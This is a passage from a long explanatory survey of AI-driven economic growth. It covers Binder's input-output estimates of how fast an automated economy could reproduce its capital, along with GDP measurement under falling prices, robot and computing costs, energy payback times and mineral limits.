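Another objection is that inventors would concentrate on the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks together. In practice, relieving a bottleneck could be very profitable. *Data-Driven Automation* includes a similar incentive. In its model, when tasks are poor substitutes, investors put more capital into the tasks for which AI has the least data, so automation keeps spreading. But firms had the same incentive in the past, so the historical automation rate already includes its effect. Automation would speed up only if AI made the hard tasks easier to automate than they used to be. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model, with their number growing with investment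 as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

Growth could even explode without complete automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research in which some tasks always need human researchers. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and does them for free, research output can reach at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what people could produce alone. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, that is about 370 times if people must do 10% of the tasks, and each further tenfold cut in the human share raises the limit another 370-fold. Research can therefore keep accelerating as long as the human share shrinks fast enough, even if it never reaches zero.

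AI must also become more efficient, so that a fixed number of chips can do more research. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed one. The central estimates are 3.45 for the shrinking human share and 1.07 for efficiency, and progress explodes in 49% of simulations. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of them, so weak links are usually not what stops an explosion. The estimate for the human share comes from software and research tasks, where the length of task AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. It provides little evidence about how quickly AI will take over nursing or construction.

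Small gains so far may also be a poor guide to later ones. Philip Trammell argues in *Workflows and Automation* that workers get better at one task by doing related ones. Lawyers who stopped reading contracts might become worse at negotiating them, so a firm may leave both tasks to people even if AI can read contracts. Once AI can do both, the firm no longer needs to keep its lawyers in practice and can automate the whole job. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes Trammell's conclusion that automating the second half of a job should matter much more than automating the first.

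### Work that people want other people to do

People may keep doing some tasks even after machines can do them. A phone can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet chess has never been more popular, and Jones would rather watch Lionel Messi play football than watch a team of robots. He expects art, music and sport that involve people to become more valuable as other things get cheaper. Laws may also reserve some tasks for people, such as approving a building.

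These two cases affect growth differently. If every new factory needs an engineer's signature, a shortage of engineers slows the building of factories. A preference for human football players would not slow industry, because football matches are not an input to steel or chips. Bayesian Investor similarly argues that industrial expansion does not need sport or, perhaps, dementia care.

Such preferences could still limit measured total output. Suppose people spend 10% of their income on services they want from other people, the amount of those services stays fixed, and the elasticity is one half. Output can then rise at most tenfold, however many goods the machines produce. The limit would be higher if people who lost other jobs moved into these services. It would disappear if the elasticity were above one, meaning that people would accept enough extra goods in place of human services.

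### How falling prices affect measured growth

Real growth is roughly an average of the growth rates of each product's output, weighted by the product's share of spending. When a product becomes very cheap, its share usually falls, so later growth in its output adds less to total growth.

In the example of office and physical work, suppose office work grows by 26% a year for 20 years, which makes it a hundred times as plentiful, while physical work stays constant. Office work's share of all spending falls from half to 1%, so measured growth falls from 11.5% in the first year to 0.3% in the last, even though office work grows at the same rate throughout.

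Measured growth here depends heavily on which year's prices statisticians use. At the first year's prices, total output rises 50-fold over the 20 years, because the extra office work still counts at its old, high price. At the last year's prices, it rises by 1%. American statisticians update prices every year and link the results, which here gives a rise of about 98%.

AI is already testing these methods. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that in 2024 and 2025, US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. If spending and output covered the same services, the price of a given amount of AI work fell by almost 90% a year. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that AI is hard to see in national statistics partly because prices fall almost as fast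 as output rises, as happened with semiconductors for decades. Firms also buy AI to make other products, and GDP doesn't count those purchases separately.

At such speeds, measured growth depends heavily on which year's prices are used, even if they are updated every year. Suppose AI services sold directly to consumers take 1% of all spending in two successive years, and their output rises 21-fold while all other output stays the same. Total output then grows by 20% at the first year's prices and by 1% at the second year's. The US formula takes the geometric average of the two growth factors (1.20 and 1.01), which gives growth of 10%.

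Falling prices can also hide gains that matter greatly to people. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* points out that when a drug loses its patent, its price drops towards the cost of making it, and its contribution to measured output collapses. Patients still get the drug, and more of them can afford it.

An industrial boom might lose less weight in measured growth than cheap software does, because investors could keep spending a large part of their income on new machines even as each machine got cheaper. Suppose the output of machines and factories grows by 80% a year, the pace of Binder's ceiling, and everything else grows by 3%. Measured growth is then about 41% a year if investment makes up half of all spending, but about 21% if it makes up 24%, as in the earlier examples. The lower figure is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

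## Calculations of how fast an automated economy could reproduce its own capital

The 80% yearly growth of machines and factories in that example comes from Binder's study of American industry. His method dates from the 1930s and 1940s and can be explained using an economy with only two industries.

### An economy that makes only steel and machines

Suppose each machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in a machine shop turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and labour is free.

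If the economy has 200 machines and puts half in each industry, the steelworks make 1,000 tonnes, and the machine shops use all of it to build 100 machines. Twenty of these replace worn-out machines and 80 are additions, so the stock grows by 40%. Any other split gives slower growth. With 150 machines in the steelworks, for example, the remaining 50 can build only 50 new ones, so the stock grows by 15% and some steel goes unused.

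This economy's maximum balanced growth rate is therefore 40% a year. Economists also call this maximum the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it for any number of industries. If new machines start work immediately instead of the following year, the 40% compounds continuously, which is equivalent to 49% a year.

In the general case, $x_i$ is the yearly output of good $i$. Each unit of output in industry $j$ uses up $a_{ij}$ units of good $i$, requires a stock of $b_{ij}$ units of it as capital, and wears out $d_{ij}$ units of that stock a year. If all industries grow at the rate $g$ and people consume nothing, the output of each good has to equal what industries use up, replace and add:

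$$x_i = \sum_j \left(a_{ij} + d_{ij} + g\,b_{ij}\right)x_j$$

In the example, steel output $S$ is ten times machine output $M$, and $M = (0.1 + g)(0.1S + M)$. Substituting $S = 10M$ gives $1 = 2(0.1 + g)$, so the growth rate $g$ is 0.40. With hundreds of industries, a computer finds the growth rate and the mix of outputs that can sustain it.

If every machine runs for twice as many hours but still wears out at the same age, growth rises from 40% to 90%, because output doubles while replacement needs stay the same. If each machine instead needs a robot operator that takes a tenth as much steel and machine time to build as the machine itself, growth falls from 40% to 35%.

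### From two industries to 398

The figures for what industries use up come from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

For *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder used the American tables for 2017, which he could match for 398 industries. He added official data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for buildings. Private firms' capital came to about $27 trillion. He added $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities because industry could not run without them. The capital data cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, so many of the 398 industries are given the same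 group average.

With free labour, no consumption and plants working their present hours, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 per year, and output doubles every 1.1 years. An economy with capital worth three years of output could grow about half as fast, at 33% a year, by investing everything. If 7% of capital wears out each year, a growth rate of 0.61 requires capital worth only about 1.5 years of output. This lower ratio is plausible because the ratio of three includes houses and other buildings that don't help build factories.

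Binder calculates which mix of industries would grow fastest, including the cost of robots and computing. In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5% and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. He warns against taking these shares literally, since prices would change along with the mix.

Most plants could produce more than they do. The US Census Bureau asks factory managers how much they could make in an emergency with round-the-clock staffing, allowing time for maintenance and tool changes. At that intensity, the free-labour rate rises to 0.85. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week without a pause, it would be 1.38. Binder expects robot-run plants to fall between these two rates, because robots can change tools faster than people but furnaces and motors still have to cool. If equipment wore out in proportion to use, the emergency rate would be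 about 0.025 lower and the 168-hour rate about 0.09 lower.

### What robots and computing cost

In Binder's calculation, robots replace manual workers, and each robot's body costs $30,000. That price assumes production on the scale of the car industry. Full-size humanoid robots have cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. A robot that works around the clock does the work of about four people. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, which covers the cost of its body in six weeks.

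Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires computing. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre's building, cooling and power supply. Binder assumes that $10^{15}$ operations per second can match a human brain, the same figure that Erdil and Besiroglu use, so one server matches about 30 brains. Because the server can run continuously and people work only about 2,000 hours a year, it replaces about 130 workers, at roughly $3,300 each. The cost per brain is about $14,000, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000.

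Including the cost of robots and computing lowers the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.56 at present working hours and from 0.85 to 0.79 at emergency intensity. The emergency figure is more consistent with the assumption that a robot does the work of four people, because a robot can do that only if its factory is open day and night.

Binder's own tables show that a tenfold increase in these costs would slow growth substantially, although he writes in his August article that it would not affect growth significantly. At emergency intensity, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18. Growth would still be explosive. A tenfold error is quite possible, since the plausible range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000.

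### Costlier materials, delays and consumption

Binder then doubles the capital that mining needs, to allow for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. He also adds an average delay of one month before new equipment becomes productive and six months for buildings. At emergency intensity, these steps lower the rate to 0.59. Each row of the table adds one assumption to the row above.

| Assumption added | Present hours | Emergency intensity | 168 hours a week |
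|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to start producing | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The last row uses a standard formula for how much people would choose to save. If the economy can grow at a maximum rate $g$, the growth rate they choose is

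$$\frac{g - \rho}{\eta}$$

The discount rate $\rho$ measures impatience, including any fear that a catastrophe will destroy the investment, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. A discount rate of 10% a year and an $\eta$ of 1.5 reproduce Binder's figures to within rounding. Estimates of $\eta$ range from about 1 to 2. With the same discount rate and a maximum of 0.59, growth would be 63% a year if $\eta$ is 1, and 28% if $\eta$ is 2, which is just below the threshold for explosive growth.

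A growth rate of 0.32 also means that people reinvest a little over half of what is left after replacing worn-out capital. People now reinvest far less. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out capital, so less than a tenth of output goes to expansion. If people reinvested only a tenth of what is left after replacement, an economy with a maximum rate of 0.59 would grow by about 6% a year.

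Binder expects saving to rise because investment would become far more profitable and because countries and firms that saved little would fall behind. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 per year by reinvesting all their output. If one did so and the other reinvested only half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. In his August article, he estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double in 20 months, a growth rate of about 0.42 per year. But in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such an economy. The figure of 0.32 is therefore much less certain than the 0.59 from which it is derived.

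### Other countries and older techniques

To check whether American data are unusual, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, using coarser tables with 45 industries. These tables give 0.54 for the United States instead of 0.61. The average across the countries is also 0.54, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, which Binder left out because of problems with their data. The figures range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The agreement between the American figure and the average suggests that the American data are not unusual, but every country's figure depends on the same kind of official capital estimates, so an error in how statisticians value old equipment could affect them all.

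Germany comes last despite its strong manufacturing industry. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that high wages may explain this. Where wages are high, firms save labour by using more machinery, which makes workers more productive but gives the economy more capital to reproduce. In American data, the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery suits an economy with cheap robots better than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery.

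In that third part, Binder lets production techniques change without assuming any new inventions. At emergency intensity, with priced labour and a separate delay for each industry, the starting rate is 0.68. Leaving out offices, payroll departments, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need raises it to 0.88. He trusts this change most. He then assumes that ordinary plants move closer to the standard of the best ones, that equipment is made cheaper and less durable, and that more robot labour replaces other machinery. With all four changes, the rate is between 1.28 and 1.41.

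Less durable equipment makes sense at these growth rates. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billion-fold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. It is unclear how much cheaper each kind of machine could become. Binder's upper figures rely on estimates by the AI model Claude, and he notes that no empirical measurements support them.

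Binder also let a computer choose among production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for the 97 industries whose products he could compare across at least some of those years. The rate is 1.12 per year if he uses only the most reliable comparisons and leaves out what human workers need. It rises to between 1.69 and 1.84 if he uses every comparison and makes several of the other changes. Overall, he estimates a rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. These rates do not include the allowance for costlier mining and energy, so they should be compared with 0.68 rather than 0.59.

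### Starting from today's economy

All these growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder first estimates the time needed to get there with a simple model. Investors put a share $f$ of the existing economy's output $Y$ into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The sector's capital $K$ then grows by

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + fY$$

If the existing economy stays the same size and the new sector starts from nothing, its capital after $t$ years is

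$$K(t) = \frac{fY}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens when its capital reaches $kY$, where $k$ is the capital-output ratio. Setting $K(T) = kY$ and solving for the time gives

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gk}{f}\right)$$

About 13% of American output now goes into structures, equipment and housing, which Binder treats as a rough upper limit for $f$. With $k$ at 3, the formula gives these times to the first doubling, in years:

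| Growth rate of the automated sector | 13% of output invested | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per year | 6.9 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| 0.6 per year | 4.5 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 per year | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 |

Cutting investment to a hundredth lengthens the wait only about two- or threefold, because the automated sector soon funds its growth from its own output. But a capital-to-output ratio of 3 is too pessimistic for this sector. A sector that reinvests all its output and grows at 0.6 per year cannot have capital worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, years of output. With a ratio of 1.7 and 13% investment, the first doubling takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5.

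Binder's more detailed model divides the American economy into 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to add more, but must keep consumption at or above its present level and net exports fixed. For almost any distant goal, the best plan is to shift quickly to the fastest-growing mix of sectors and stay there until near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem.

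The sectors grow at very different speeds. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important sectors, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses utilities to measure the economy's overall size. The table shows how many years utility output takes to double at emergency intensity.

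| Share of output saved | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. Saving more than 70% hardly helps, because the machinery, metal and construction industries cannot expand fast enough to use the extra money. Scrapping houses and shops for materials would save at most a few months. With 50% saving and a half-year delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

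A doubling in 4.3 years means average growth of 17% a year, a little slower than the American war economy grew from 1940 to 1943. Growth during the second doubling averages 35% a year. If utilities are a fair guide to total output, growth would therefore become explosive only after several years of full automation.

The world as a whole might shift to the mix of production that rapid growth requires faster than the United States would, because its current mix is already closer. The United States imports much of its machinery and metal, and China alone makes about half of the world's steel. But the shift could also be slower than Binder estimates, because the calculation assumes that full automation works from the first day and that investors respond at once.

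### Rougher estimates for robots

Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar had already estimated for Forethought how quickly robots could double their number with today's physical technology and abundant AI to control them. Their first method compares the output of American manufacturers with their capital. In 2022 these manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they have. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four, and estimate a year or less.

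Their second method calculates how long a robot would take to earn back what it cost to make. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night under expert AI direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and cost $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that makes the robot, because manufacturers spread that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, most factories would be new, and the cost of each robot would have to include a far larger share of the factory's cost. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one to two years, and removing the cost of human designers and managers lowers it to about one year.

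Binder's result of just over a year agrees with both estimates, but this is weak confirmation because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method, and Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the second. Their main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while their appendix ends with "a few years".

### Could chip factories keep up?

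Advanced chip factories are among the most complex in the world and depend on specialised machines with few suppliers, so doubling chip production every year might be much harder than doubling steel production. In a reply to a reader, Binder argues that chips are too small a part of the economy's capital to hold back growth, even if they cost far more than he assumes, and that the industry can make up for long building times by starting more factories at once. In his model, data centres account for only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy. He adds that he has not studied this in detail, and that a shortage could be hidden within one of the model's broader sectors.

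He estimates that, at emergency intensity, there would be about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers. If each robot needs as much computing power as a brain, 100 million robots working around the clock would need about ten times the computing power of those chips. At the recent pace of one doubling every ten months, computing power would grow tenfold in just under three years.

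If Binder is right about the brain, then chips would not hold back the first doubling of output. If AI workers needed a hundred times as much computing, reaching the same pace would take more than eight years, and chips could well become the tightest limit. Binder accepts that a requirement a thousand times higher would greatly slow growth, but expects the slowdown to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

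### Who would buy the output

Firms today build factories because they expect someone to buy the products. In an economy that doubled every year, the buyers could mostly be other firms. This is the case in Binder's fastest-growing mix, where firms buy steel, machines and buildings to make more of them. Growth can continue without any increase in consumption as long as the owners want to expand.

They would presumably want to build more only if they expected it to be used eventually. Ordinary consumer demand could absorb the output for the first eight or nine years of the boom. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, of which the first would take four to five years and each later one two years or less.

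Beyond that point, Binder relies on new products and on rivalry between states. States might keep building because, if industry doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production, and with it a great military advantage. Whether rivalry would have this effect depends on politics and cannot be determined from input-output tables. If owners lost interest in expanding, they would save less and growth would slow, even though the factories could still reproduce at the same rate.

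### How much the calculation can bear

Leontief's success with steel provides only limited support for Binder's use of the tables. The American economy was broadly similar in 1945 and 1950, whereas machinery has 16 times its present share in Binder's fastest-growing mix. The tables record average costs at the prices and scale of 2017. Industries that expanded so much might run short of good sites or specialised parts and need more capital per unit of output, or mass production might lower their costs, as it has for solar panels.

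Assuming that production techniques stay fixed could make the growth estimates too high or too low, though over longer periods techniques seem more likely to improve. Based on experience in other industries, Forethought suggests that the number of robots would double between one and five times before cheaper production made that number grow twice as fast.

Binder discloses that Claude helped with all aspects of the project and that he wrote the appendices "with heavy AI assistance". The appendices contain most of the data choices, so mistakes there could change the results. In May 2026 he revised the robot and computing costs, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The main result is still relatively easy to check, because it comes from public data and a few lines of algebra, and only a large error would change the conclusion. Even if industry needed twice as much capital as the official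 figures show, the emergency rate would still be above 0.3, or about 35% a year, before consumption. The faster rates in the third part depend much more on untested judgements.

Other critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that it is much use for predicting the future. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That is a fair description of the calculations, which assume full automation and a planner who wants growth.

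Binder separately argues that these conditions are less demanding than they look. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because people from other jobs could move into that work, though they would need time to retrain. He also argues that slow adoption would only delay the boom. In his simple model, cutting outside investment from 13% of output to 0.1% delays the first doubling by eight years but leaves the later growth rate the same. But this result holds only if the owners of the automated sector keep reinvesting everything it makes. If they reinvested only half, the sector would grow at 0.3 per year instead of 0.6, and with outside investment at 0.1% of output, the first doubling would take almost 23 years.

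## Physical calculations: energy, minerals and heat

Binder's factories could reproduce at the rates he calculates only if they had enough energy and raw materials. Building power plants takes energy, which limits how fast the energy supply can grow. The size of the economy is also limited, because the Earth has a fixed amount of copper and receives a fixed amount of sunlight each year. An economy that could double every month might still have to stop growing within a year.

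### How fast energy supply would have to grow

Output can grow faster than energy use if energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, falls. In 2025 world output grew by 3.1% and energy use by 1.3%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Energy intensity therefore fell by nearly 2%, which was also its average yearly fall from 2010 to 2019.

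Suppose output grew by 30% in a year and energy intensity fell by 2%. Energy use would then multiply by

$$1.30 \times 0.98 = 1.274$$

so supply would have to grow by about 27%. Total energy supply has never grown at anything like that rate. Electricity supply has grown faster than energy as a whole, but its record is also far below 27%.

| Electricity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| World, 1900–2022 | 5.1% |
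| World, 1950–1960 | 9.2% |
| World, 1960–1970 | 7.9% |
| World, 2025 | 3% |
| World, 2026 (forecast) | 3.6% |
| China, 2000–2005 | 13% |
| China, 2004 | 15% |
| China, 2025 | 5% |
| China, January–October 2026 | 3.7% |

The long-run world figure is calculated from the 1900 and 2022 totals in Visualizing Energy's *World electricity generation since 1900*, and the forecast comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). China's rates for 2000–2005 are calculated from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Electricity Balance Sheet*. The latest Chinese figure, from etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026), is well below the 5.5% the IEA forecast for the year.

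These growth rates depend on demand as well as on how fast countries can build. China's generating capacity grew by 10.9% in the year to October 2026, about three times as fast as its electricity use, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). The average plant ran for 214 fewer hours in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, partly because wind and solar farms, which run for fewer hours than coal plants, expanded fastest. Still, China could probably have supplied more electricity if demand had been higher.

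Solar power has already grown at the required rate for a decade. According to *Global Electricity Review 2026*, by the energy think tank Ember, solar generation rose from 256 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 2,778 in 2025, or 27% a year. In 2025 it grew by 30%. But solar started from a very small base and still supplies less than 9% of the world's electricity. For total electricity generation to have grown by 27% in 2025, the world would have had to add more than 13 times as much generation as solar added. If solar keeps growing by 27% a year, it will match today's total electricity generation in about ten years.

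Better efficiency could not easily make up for energy supply growing more slowly than output. If energy supply grew by 9% a year, as electricity did in the 1950s, 30% annual output growth would require energy intensity (energy used per dollar of output) to fall by 16% a year. Growth that came mainly from better software or medicines might need little extra energy, but an industrial boom would more likely raise energy intensity, because making metals and machinery takes much more energy per dollar than most services do.

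### Why payback time limits growth

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it takes to deliver as much energy as people used to build it. Let $P$ be the energy the system delivers per day and $T$ its payback time in days. Adding capacity that delivers one megajoule a day then takes $T$ megajoules. Since construction cannot use more energy than the system delivers,

$$T\,\frac{dP}{dt} \le P \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} \le \frac{1}{T}$$

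An energy payback time of half a year limits growth to a continuous rate of 2 per year, or a doubling about every four months. Reaching that limit would require using all energy to build more power systems. If the rest of the economy used 80% of the energy, the limit would fall to 0.4 per year.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* extends this idea to other industries, since steel mills also need steel and machine tools help to make machine tools. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce the amount of its product needed, directly and indirectly, to build that equipment. Binder calculates these times from the American tables for 2017, assuming robot labour, emergency working hours and no equipment that serves only human workers. He compares an economy with the present energy mix to one that runs on electricity from today's solar panels.

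| | Present energy mix | All-electric, solar |
|---|---|---|
| Payback: electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Payback: oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback: machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback: iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Maximum growth of the whole economy | 1.15 per year | 0.48 per year |

The whole economy grows more slowly than any single industry's payback time would allow, because each industry also has to supply all the others. In the solar economy, electricity is the bottleneck. Its payback time alone limits growth to 0.64 per year, and the needs of other industries lower this to 0.48, which compounds to about 62% a year.

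That is still explosive growth, but it is below Binder's main result of 0.59, even though it leaves out construction delays. The 0.59 assumes doubled mining capital, which is probably too little for an economy that had to run entirely on present solar technology. Storage would slow growth further, and Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of batteries would not be enough to make solar power reliable. Cheaper panels would speed growth up. Panel prices fell by 90% between 2015 and 2024, according to PV Tech's *Global solar generation met three-quarters of new power demand in 2025*.

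Improving the energy supply alone can raise growth only by a limited amount. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 per year with the present energy mix to about 1.5, and output would double about every five and a half months. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth.

### A solar system that lasts one year

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. A fast-growing economy has little need for panels that last that long, so Binder asks how little material a solar power system would need if it had to work for only one year.

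His panel is a plastic film that a machine rolls out across the ground and fastens with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick, turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light very well. In a sunny place, a square metre delivers about 40 watts averaged over day and night. Making the panel alone takes about 4 megajoules per square metre, half of it for the plastic. The panel generates that much energy in a little over a day.

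Cables, converters and batteries lengthen the time a power system needs to generate the energy used to build it. Binder's design stores power in iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the electricity, but the ore costs almost nothing. A system with storage that sends power 1,000 km takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. Nearly two thirds of that energy goes into the electrical equipment, mainly the long-distance line.

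The factories that make all this also take energy to build, and fast growth makes that cost more important. If the number of factories grows at the rate $g$, their average age is $1/g$. At 0.1 per day, the average factory has been running for only ten days, so the energy used to build it has to be spread over very little output. With $T_0$ as the payback time without factories, the growth rate satisfies

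$$g\,(T_0 + gC) = 1$$

The constant $C$ measures the energy used to build the factories. For each production step, Binder multiplies the step's contribution to the payback time by the time a plant must run before it has processed as much energy as went into building it. For an aluminium smelter, that time is 16 days. Adding up all the steps gives a $C$ of 154 days squared. With a $T_0$ of 10.4 days, the equation gives growth of 0.054 per day, so the system doubles in 13 days, compared with 7 if building factories took no energy.

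The last column of the next table also includes the time needed to process materials and build factories.

| Design | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

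Storage shortens the doubling time of the long-distance system because the line can carry a steady current instead of the midday peak, which would take much more aluminium. If every transport link in the supply chain added up to twelve days, the doubling times would still be between about ten days and a month. They would also be about a month, before counting delays, if the factories contained as much capital as today's.

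The assumption that looks least realistic is that most plants take two or three weeks to build, when large factories now usually take a year or more. But if every plant took a year, the same method would still give a doubling time of only about seven weeks for the long-distance system with storage. Building the plants takes so little energy compared with what passes through them that the economy could start many of them long before it needed them.

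### Minimum energy and untested parts

Better chemistry could not shorten the payback time indefinitely. Most metals occur in nature bound to oxygen or sulphur, and separating them from oxygen takes a minimum amount of energy that no technology can avoid. Chemists calculate this minimum from the difference between the raw material and the product in Gibbs free energy, the part of a substance's energy that can do useful work. For aluminium, the minimum is 29 megajoules per kilogram. Current production takes about 76, but that includes the fuel burned to generate electricity and so overstates the gap. The best aluminium and iron plants use no more than about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on this.

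If every material in Binder's design took only the minimum energy to make, the payback time of the long-distance system would fall from 10.4 to 3.4 days, a useful gain but much smaller than the gain from making the system thinner and less durable. Engineers also can't reach the minimum for many materials. Making copper from sulphide ore releases energy in theory, because the sulphur burns, but miners have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and crushing it takes far more energy than the chemistry.

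Several parts of the design have never worked at the required scale or for long enough. Perovskite cells with two absorbing layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but Binder's panels would have to survive a year of rain and sun behind extremely thin protective layers, and the design has no simple fallback if they don't. The battery uses a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. If it failed, the design would still work with a simpler catalyst, which would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

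Binder used Claude to develop the design, size the factories and estimate how long they would take to build. An independent engineering study might find missing parts. But the energy required is spread over many materials, so an error in the estimate for one material would not change the result much. Even if the whole system and the factories each took five times as much energy, the system would double in roughly six weeks, not counting delays.

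This makes it unlikely that energy alone would prevent an economy from doubling within a month or two, but it does not show that an economy could grow that fast. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have long supply chains and need very precise manufacturing. Binder thinks these requirements could limit growth more tightly than energy does, but finds them much harder to analyse from first principles.

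### Metals, oil and the size of the economy

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock with present designs would take about as much new copper as all past mining has produced, some 800 million tonnes. Miners usually take the richest ore first, and the average grade, the share of copper in the ore, has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, so Binder assumes that the capital needed per tonne rises in inverse proportion to the grade.

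| Size of the economy | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

This gradual rise may end at a grade of about 0.1%. In richer ore, copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can free by crushing the rock. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that below this grade, single copper atoms are locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, so extracting them requires destroying the crystals chemically. Estimates suggest this would take 100 to 1,000 times more energy. Nickel, zinc, tin, lead, gold and silver have similar barriers, but iron and aluminium do not because they are common in ordinary rock.

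Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and most overhead power lines already use it. It conducts 61% as well as copper, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section for the same resistance, but it weighs half as much. An economy short of copper would have somewhat bulkier motors and cables and would need more electricity for smelting, which takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne of aluminium. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the maximum growth rate by only about 0.02 per year over the first few doublings.

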